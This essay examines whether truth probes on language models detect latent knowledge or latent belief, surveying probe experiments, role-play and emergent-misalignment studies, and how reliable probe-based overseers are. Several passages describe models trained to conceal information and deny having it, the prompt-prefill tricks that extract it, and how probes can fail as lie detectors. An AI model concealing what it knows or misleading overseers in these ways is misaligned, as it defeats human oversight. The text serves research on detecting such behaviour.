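In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues asked models to name a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's maker or a musician's record label, because such facts are hard to guess and have one clear answer. For 64% of the questions, on average, the model's 1,000 or so answers did not include the reference answer, so the researchers added it to the candidates before scoring.

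One question is which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives the scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true when asked | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
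| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| *Correct-incorrect pairs in the right order* | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so by the paper's definition the model knows the fact perfectly. However, none of the probe's scores reaches 0.5, so using it to label each answer true or false would label all six false. A model can therefore have perfect knowledge in this sense even if nothing in its activations amounts to accepting the right answer. The model's own response also depends on how the question is asked. It almost never writes "Volvo Buses", but when asked whether that answer is correct, it gives "true" a probability of 98%. It does the same for "BMW Group".

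Gekhman and colleagues also counted the questions where no sampled answer was correct in any wording, the model had a probability below 1% of writing the reference answer, and the probe still ranked that answer above every wrong one. These made up 7.2% of all questions. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because with 100 different wrong answers a random ranking would put the right one first about once in 101 questions. The probe also could not simply have been favouring answers the model was likely to write, because the model was extremely unlikely to write these.

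In the same experiment, the probe ranked a correct answer first for 32.0% of the questions, averaged over the three models, and a wrong answer first for the rest, although the list always included a correct one. On the factive reading, the model lacks knowledge in the cases where the probe favoured a wrong answer. On the non-factive reading, the probe may sometimes have correctly identified a false belief. Gekhman and colleagues did not examine whether the models stuck to these wrong answers, so their results don't show whether it did.

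In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions where they tend to repeat popular errors. They took 50 questions with known answers, subtracted the average activations for the wrong answers from those for the right one, and averaged the differences to get a direction. For a new question, they chose the candidate answer whose activations lay furthest along that direction. On TruthfulQA, five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters gave the highest probability to the right answer 28.7% to 39.5% of the time, while this method picked the right answer 72.1% to 81.2% of the time.

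This direction may not show that these models have the truth in their activations and repeat the myth anyway, because it came from other TruthfulQA questions. A direction from school science questions did not work on TruthfulQA, although it did help with other factual questions. In two of the models, the directions for different tasks were also nearly at right angles to each other. If they all picked up a single representation of what is true, we would expect the science direction to work on misconceptions too. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models represent several kinds of correctness separately. The TruthfulQA direction may instead have picked up something typical of right answers in that dataset, such as a more cautious tone.

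### Why the probe may be right

When a probe finds the correct answer but the model gives a wrong one, the model may treat the correct answer as true but output something else. This explanation fits the quirky models well, since they answer correctly when "Alice" replaces "Bob" in the prompt. Another possibility is that the activations contain the information but the model doesn't use it. The probe could also have learned from its training examples to work out the answer itself, using other information in the activations.

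This last explanation is serious because most of these comparisons give the probe an advantage. Liu and colleagues trained their probes on many labeled examples but gave the models no examples when asking them questions. When they finetuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, it beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe remained 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. Much of the probe's lead may therefore have come from its training on labeled examples.

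Several controls limit how much a probe can learn for itself. The simplest is to keep the tested facts out of its training data. Gekhman and colleagues removed overlapping questions, and Villuri and colleagues tested each argument structure with a probe trained only on the other 29. A probe may still exploit general features of the task, so Villuri and colleagues also trained one on the activations for the conclusion without its premises. Its AUROC was 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were present. Much of the signal therefore came from how plausible the conclusion sounded by itself. The conclusion alone was much less informative when the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one with their roles exchanged. The probe then scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

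A researcher can also test the probe on a task the model can't do. Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether the ant ended at a given position. The probe's AUROC was only 0.581 for paths of four to six moves, so it could not do the task when the model couldn't. It was 0.704 for paths of two or three moves, which the model could partly follow.

When a model writes its own answer, a probe may detect that the answer looks bad. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions and had two stronger language models grade them. For the 4B model, a classifier using ten visible features, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader can recognize without looking at activations.

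Gekhman and colleagues also trained the probe mostly on questions the model had answered correctly, so that the activations would contain the information the labels referred to. On such questions, the true answer is also the one the model believes, so the probe could have learned to detect either truth or belief.

None of these controls shows whether the model uses the information. The worked examples in the study by Villuri and colleagues are some evidence that it can, because they brought the model's answers into line with a ranking already present in its output scores. But neither Villuri and colleagues nor Gekhman and colleagues altered the activations to test this directly.

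Even a well-controlled case gives little support to the factive reading, whether or not the model uses the information the probe finds. If the model takes the right answer to be true, a probe that reads beliefs would report it too. If it doesn't, the probe has found information about the world that the model doesn't know, since even the weaker sense of "know" requires true belief.

### Answering in character

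A model that plays Charles Darwin will say that a luminiferous aether carries light waves. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether models represent such false claims as true while in the role. They used ten historical figures and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, they wrote 120 false claims that the person would have accepted and 120 false claims on the same topics that the person would have rejected.

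They put Llama 3.3 70B into these roles by prompting it, by finetuning it on 300 in-character answers, and by Open Character Training, a longer procedure based on a written description of the character's voice and worldview. For comparison, they finetuned a model on bad medical advice. Such narrow training can make a model behave harmfully in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They trained the probe on Marks and Tegmark's statements and rescaled its output so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

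In the behavioural tests, each model was made to assert a false claim and then told that many experts disagree. It was also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift in the probe's reading towards "true" | Model stood by the claim | Model reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
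| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model finetuned on in-character answers identified itself as the right person 98% of the time, but its probe readings hardly moved. Claims the person would have accepted scored 0.43, versus 0.86 for claims that were true both then and now. When challenged, the model often withdrew the false claim while staying in character. The most natural explanation is that it doesn't believe what it says in the role. The model has learned modern science, so its beliefs largely match the truth here, as they do in the quirky models.

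The probe might instead have been detecting what the character would endorse. To check this, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to separate the false claims a person would have accepted from those the person would have rejected. It was 95.2% accurate, so the activations contain this information. But the second probe's direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003, where 0 means a right angle. The cosine similarity of two random directions would typically differ from 0 by about 0.023. Endorsement within a role and truth are therefore separate features, as far as these probes can detect.

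The result is slightly less surprising than it sounds, because both groups of claims were false, so truth couldn't have helped the second probe separate them. Ying and colleagues also found that such angles can make two truth directions look less related than they are. But the truth probe gave the two groups similar scores, which is further evidence that it wasn't simply detecting the character's opinions.

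Some of the study's results don't fit a probe that reads truth. In the model with emergent misalignment, the readings that shifted by 0.28, more than a quarter of the way towards "true", were for claims that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible. These claims were just as false after the finetuning as before. In the role-playing models, the readings also helped predict which false claims a model would defend. The models defended claims that scored one standard deviation below the average about 7% of the time, and those one standard deviation above it about 27% of the time. Truth can't explain this difference, because all the claims were false. Belief or plausibility could, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track something like coherence or likelihood.

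Open Character Training is the hardest case to interpret. The model stood by its claims about as often as the misaligned one, but the probe's reading shifted less. An interpretationist might say that the model had largely come to believe the claims and that the probe still tracked the truth. The difference between the shifts is smaller than it appears in the table, because 0.124 was measured at layer 30 and 0.28 at layer 56. At layer 56, the probe's reading for claims the character would have accepted rose by 0.201 relative to claims the character would have rejected.

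The model was also still playing a role, because the prompt assigning it was present throughout the tests. Someone playing Darwin well would defend the aether against a sceptical visitor and rely on it when answering questions about light. The same behaviour would be much stronger evidence of belief if it continued without the prompt, for instance when a user asked for help with an optics experiment.

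## Choosing between "latent knowledge" and "latent belief"

When a probe classifies the statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, a researcher might say that the model has latent knowledge of this, a latent belief in it, or a high credence in it (a credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1). More cautiously, she might say only that the model encodes information about whether Sydney is the capital. The table shows when each description would be correct for a statement p, using the weaker sense of "know" that doesn't require justification.

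| | Latent knowledge that p | Latent belief that p | High credence in p | Encoded information about whether p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p is true, and the model takes it to be true | Correct | Correct | Correct | Usually correct |
| p is true, but the model takes it to be false | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Possibly correct |
| p is false, but the model takes it to be true | Incorrect | Correct | Correct | Possibly correct |
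| p is false, and the model takes it to be false | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Usually correct |

"Knowledge" and "belief" differ only when the model accepts a false statement. "Encoded information" can be correct in every case, because it means only that the activations differ systematically between true and false statements. It leaves open whether the model accepts a given statement.

"Credence" matches "belief" in the table, but it also distinguishes a model that gives p a 55% chance from one that gives it 99%. Another advantage is that people know how to reward honest reports of credences. Friedl and colleagues compare ELK with the study of proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster does best by reporting her true probability. Under one such rule, her penalty is (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it doesn't, where q is her forecast. If she thinks the chance of rain is 70%, her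 expected penalty is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q². This is lowest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. A forecast of 100% would raise it to 0.30.

However, the scores of most truth probes aren't credences. The number that Smolin and Wilder infer from a model's responses is much closer to a credence. They call it a latent belief, but they assume that the probabilities a model states vary around it, so it is on the same scale as a probability.

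### How recent papers use "knowledge"

Papers from 2025 and 2026 use "knowledge" in both the factive and non-factive senses, sometimes within a single abstract. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use the non-factive sense when they describe "internal probabilistic knowledge" and examine methods for "probing the veracity of that knowledge", which would not need checking if it had to be true.

Slocum and colleagues also use "knowledge" non-factively in the phrase "implanted knowledge", since the claims they implanted were mostly false. In the same abstract, they compare the resulting beliefs with "genuine knowledge". That phrase is factive in practice, because they use a model's representations of true statements for the comparison. But "genuine" also indicates that the model learned something in its ordinary training and holds it firmly, so truth is only part of the contrast.

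Friedl and colleagues write that it would be useful to elicit an AI's "knowledge, or beliefs", treating the two words as near-synonyms. This sense is non-factive because an honest report of a belief can be false, yet they say in the same sentence that the purpose is to learn facts about the world. In an appendix, they define a variable as "knowable" only if the agent's observations determine its true value with probability 1. That definition is factive, so the paper's technical use of "know" is stricter than its informal one.

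Other papers use "knowledge" only for what is true, but don't require the model to believe it. Villuri and colleagues use "behavior-concealed knowledge" for cases where a probe finds correct answers that the model doesn't give. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which trains a second persona to report what a model has concealed, introduces latent knowledge through earlier work on "truthful representations" and on probes that recover correct answers. Under the test in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, a model could give the same wrong identifier in 49 of 50 samples and still have latent knowledge of the right one. If the model believes either, it presumably believes the wrong one, so "encoded information" would describe the right one better.

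"Secret knowledge" is harder to classify. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model learned from 500 examples to answer questions about health and lifestyle as if the user were a woman. The examples never stated the user's gender, so the model had to infer it, and further training taught it to deny knowing. A second, smaller language model then had to guess the gender using various elicitation methods. The most effective methods included starting the first model's reply with words such as "My secret is" and letting it continue.

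The experimenters chose the secret, so what the model concealed was true by design, and "knowledge" is factive here. But if a man talked to the same model, it would probably still treat him as a woman, and the methods that revealed its knowledge before would now reveal a false belief.

### How often a "true" reading is right

If a company announces a probe that detects a model's latent knowledge with 95% accuracy, an overseer who takes "knowledge" in its ordinary sense may expect about 95% of the statements the probe labels "true" to be true. She could be badly mistaken if the figure measures how often the probe correctly identifies what the model believes.

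Suppose she uses the probe on 2,000 hard statements, half of them true, and the model judges 70% of each half correctly. It accepts 700 true statements and 300 false ones. Suppose the probe also misreads the model's opinion 5% of the time, whether or not the model is right. The probe reads "true" for 680 of the true statements (0.95 × 700 + 0.05 × 300) and 320 of the false ones (0.95 × 300 + 0.05 × 700), so only 68% of its 1,000 "true" readings are correct.

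More generally, if the probe reads the model's opinion correctly at a rate r and the model is right at a rate m, the share of correct readings is

rm + (1 − r)(1 − m).

With r = 0.95 and m = 0.70, this is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.68. If m is 0.98 instead, the result is 0.93. People usually test probes on questions they can answer themselves, and a capable model will get most of these right. The overseer might therefore see 93% accuracy in testing and expect the same on hard questions. Improving the probe would hardly help her on those questions, because even a perfect probe of the model's opinion would be right only 70% of the time.

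The 68% figure holds only if the probe's errors are independent of the model's. If all of the probe's misreadings fell on statements the model gets wrong, each would turn a mistake into a correct reading, and 75% of the readings would be correct. If they all fell on statements the model gets right, the figure would be 65%.

How often the statement is true also matters. Suppose somebody has tampered with a camera in one case in ten, and the statement is that tampering occurred. If the model is right 70% of the time, a "true" reading would be correct only about 19% of the time, because false alarms from the cases without tampering would outnumber the real detections. If the model is right 98% of the time, a "true" reading would be correct about 60% of the time.

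The overseer's choice among these figures depends on how she plans to use the reading. The table again covers the case where half the statements are true and the errors are independent.

| What the overseer wants to find out | What she needs | Model right 70% of the time | Model right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model believes what it said | How often the probe reads the model's opinion correctly | 95% | 95% |
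| Whether the statement is true | That rate, and how often the model is right on such questions | 68% | 93% |
| Whether the model is mistaken, when the reading conflicts with an answer key | Both rates, and the answer key | 89% | 28% |

Detecting lies requires comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. A probe that always identified the truth would be a poor lie detector. If a completely honest model is wrong about 30% of hard questions, the probe's output would differ from 30% of its answers to them, and someone using the probe to detect lies would falsely accuse the model each time. A probe that identified the model's beliefs with 95% accuracy would lead to false accusations on only 5% of the answers.

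To learn facts, she needs to know how reliable the probe is and how reliable the model is on the kind of question she is asking. Nobody can directly measure the model's reliability on the hardest questions, which is the problem that motivated ELK.

Correcting a model's errors requires knowing both what is true and what the model believes, from separate sources. The last row of the table shows why this is difficult with a good model. A model that is right about 98% of 2,000 statements makes 40 mistakes, and the probe detects 38 of them. But the probe also misreads 98 of the 1,960 statements that the model gets right. Only 38 of the 136 conflicts between the probe's readings and the answer key are therefore real mistakes by the model, so correcting all 136 would mostly mean retraining the model on things it already had right.

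After a correction, the overseer also has to check whether the belief has changed in the right way. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) measured this in small models of the time in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*. If a correction makes a model accept that a viper is a vertebrate, the model should also accept paraphrases of that claim and its consequence that a viper has a brain. Its view on whether vipers are venomous should stay the same. They urged researchers to test correction methods on wrong answers instead of on arbitrary changes to a model's answers, and found that correcting wrong answers was the harder test.

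### The case for "latent belief"

The main advantage of "latent belief" is that it doesn't imply that what a probe detects is true. If the company had announced that its probe detects latent *beliefs* with 95% accuracy, the overseer would have had an obvious reason to ask how often those beliefs are true.

"Belief" is also the better fit for detecting lies and deception. Smolin and Wilder observe that people define deception relative to beliefs, so anyone who wants to measure deception in a model already assumes that the model has beliefs. A detector of latent knowledge, in the factive sense, would not help when a model lies about something it is wrong about. For example, a model might believe that Australia's capital is Sydney but answer "Melbourne", when the capital is actually Canberra.

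The change also has a precedent. In 2021, Hase and colleagues chose "belief" over "knowledge", the term used in related work on editing models. They explained that they wanted to study the beliefs *of* language models, whereas a model may contain a great deal of knowledge "to us". An encyclopedia contains knowledge in this second sense, because readers can learn from it even though it believes nothing. Similarly, if a probe extracts a correct answer that the model doesn't accept, the answer may become knowledge for the researcher without having been knowledge for the model.

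### The case for "latent knowledge"

The strongest reason to keep "knowledge" is that it describes the goal of the research. The owner of a vault wants to know where her diamond is. A research programme called "eliciting latent belief" might seem to have succeeded once it had faithfully extracted a system's beliefs, even mistaken ones, and someone might then neglect the equally important question of whether those beliefs are true.

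The term "belief" still implies a connection with truth. *Are language models rational?* (2024) explains that truth is the standard of correctness for belief in a way that it isn't for other states. Someone who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant can imagine that she is without making a mistake, but if she believes it, her belief is defective, even if it makes her more confident in the kitchen. Calling a model's latent belief false therefore implies that something needs correcting.

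Defenders of "knowledge" can also point out that computer scientists have long used the word for things that may be false. A knowledge base is a store of sentences from which a program draws conclusions, and programmers often talk about inconsistent knowledge bases, whose sentences can't all be true. *Acting with Reasoning*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, states that knowledge in an AI system is "typically not necessarily true" and is justified only by its usefulness. The textbook distinguishes knowledge from belief mainly by how long it lasts. Knowledge is general information that a system takes to be true over a long period, while beliefs change as new information arrives.

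Under this distinction, a misconception that a language model learned in training would count as "knowledge", and something it had just picked up from a prompt would count as "belief". This usage is coherent, but it isn't what researchers usually mean when they ask whether a probe has found knowledge, and policymakers and journalists are unlikely to understand the word that way. *Belief in the Machine* (2024), a study of how language models handle these concepts, takes the ordinary view that "false knowledge is a contradiction in terms".

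Computer scientists don't seem firmly committed to the non-factive sense. In the survey by Fierro and colleagues, 44% of them thought knowledge should be defined differently for humans and non-humans, while 34% thought the definition should be the same. This result gives some support to a special sense for machines, but most of the computer scientists rejected the only definition in the survey that lacked a truth condition. Fierro and colleagues also describe researchers who attached a store of statements, which they called a "belief bank", to a language model to make its answers more consistent.

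The last objection to "belief" is that people disagree about what a belief is, whether language models have any, and whether probes detect them. It is also unclear what would hold the beliefs. Smolin and Wilder list several candidates, including the underlying model, an instance of it in one conversation, and a persona it has taken on. When a model playing Darwin defends the aether, a researcher who says that "the model" believes in the aether has to decide which of these she means.

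Saying "knowledge" instead of "belief" doesn't avoid these disputes, because knowledge entails belief on the standard view, which *Belief in the Machine* adopts as an axiom. *Are language models rational?* argues from this view that language models have beliefs, since they seem to know a lot about the world. Anyone who denies that models have beliefs should therefore deny that they have knowledge, at least in the ordinary sense, and speak of encoded information instead.

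Hase and colleagues answer people who would prefer a more technical word than "belief" by quoting the philosopher Daniel Dennett on whether raccoons have beliefs. Dennett says one could call a raccoon's state a "registration" or a "data-structure", but one would still predict the raccoon's behaviour by the ordinary logic of belief. This is a good reason to use "belief" when a model's behaviour follows that logic, but not when the only evidence is a probe's accuracy. Hase and colleagues found that models with about 100 million parameters gave consistent answers to reworded questions less than 70% of the time, and concluded that these models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

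The arguments for "knowledge" mostly concern the aim of the research, while those for "belief" concern what a particular method has found. A researcher can keep "eliciting latent knowledge" as the name of the problem and avoid "latent knowledge" when she reports a result. If the model's answers and decisions are consistent with a probe's reading, or she has evidence that the model is concealing what it thinks, she can report a latent belief. If she only has a probe that predicts the answer key, "encoded information" is safer.
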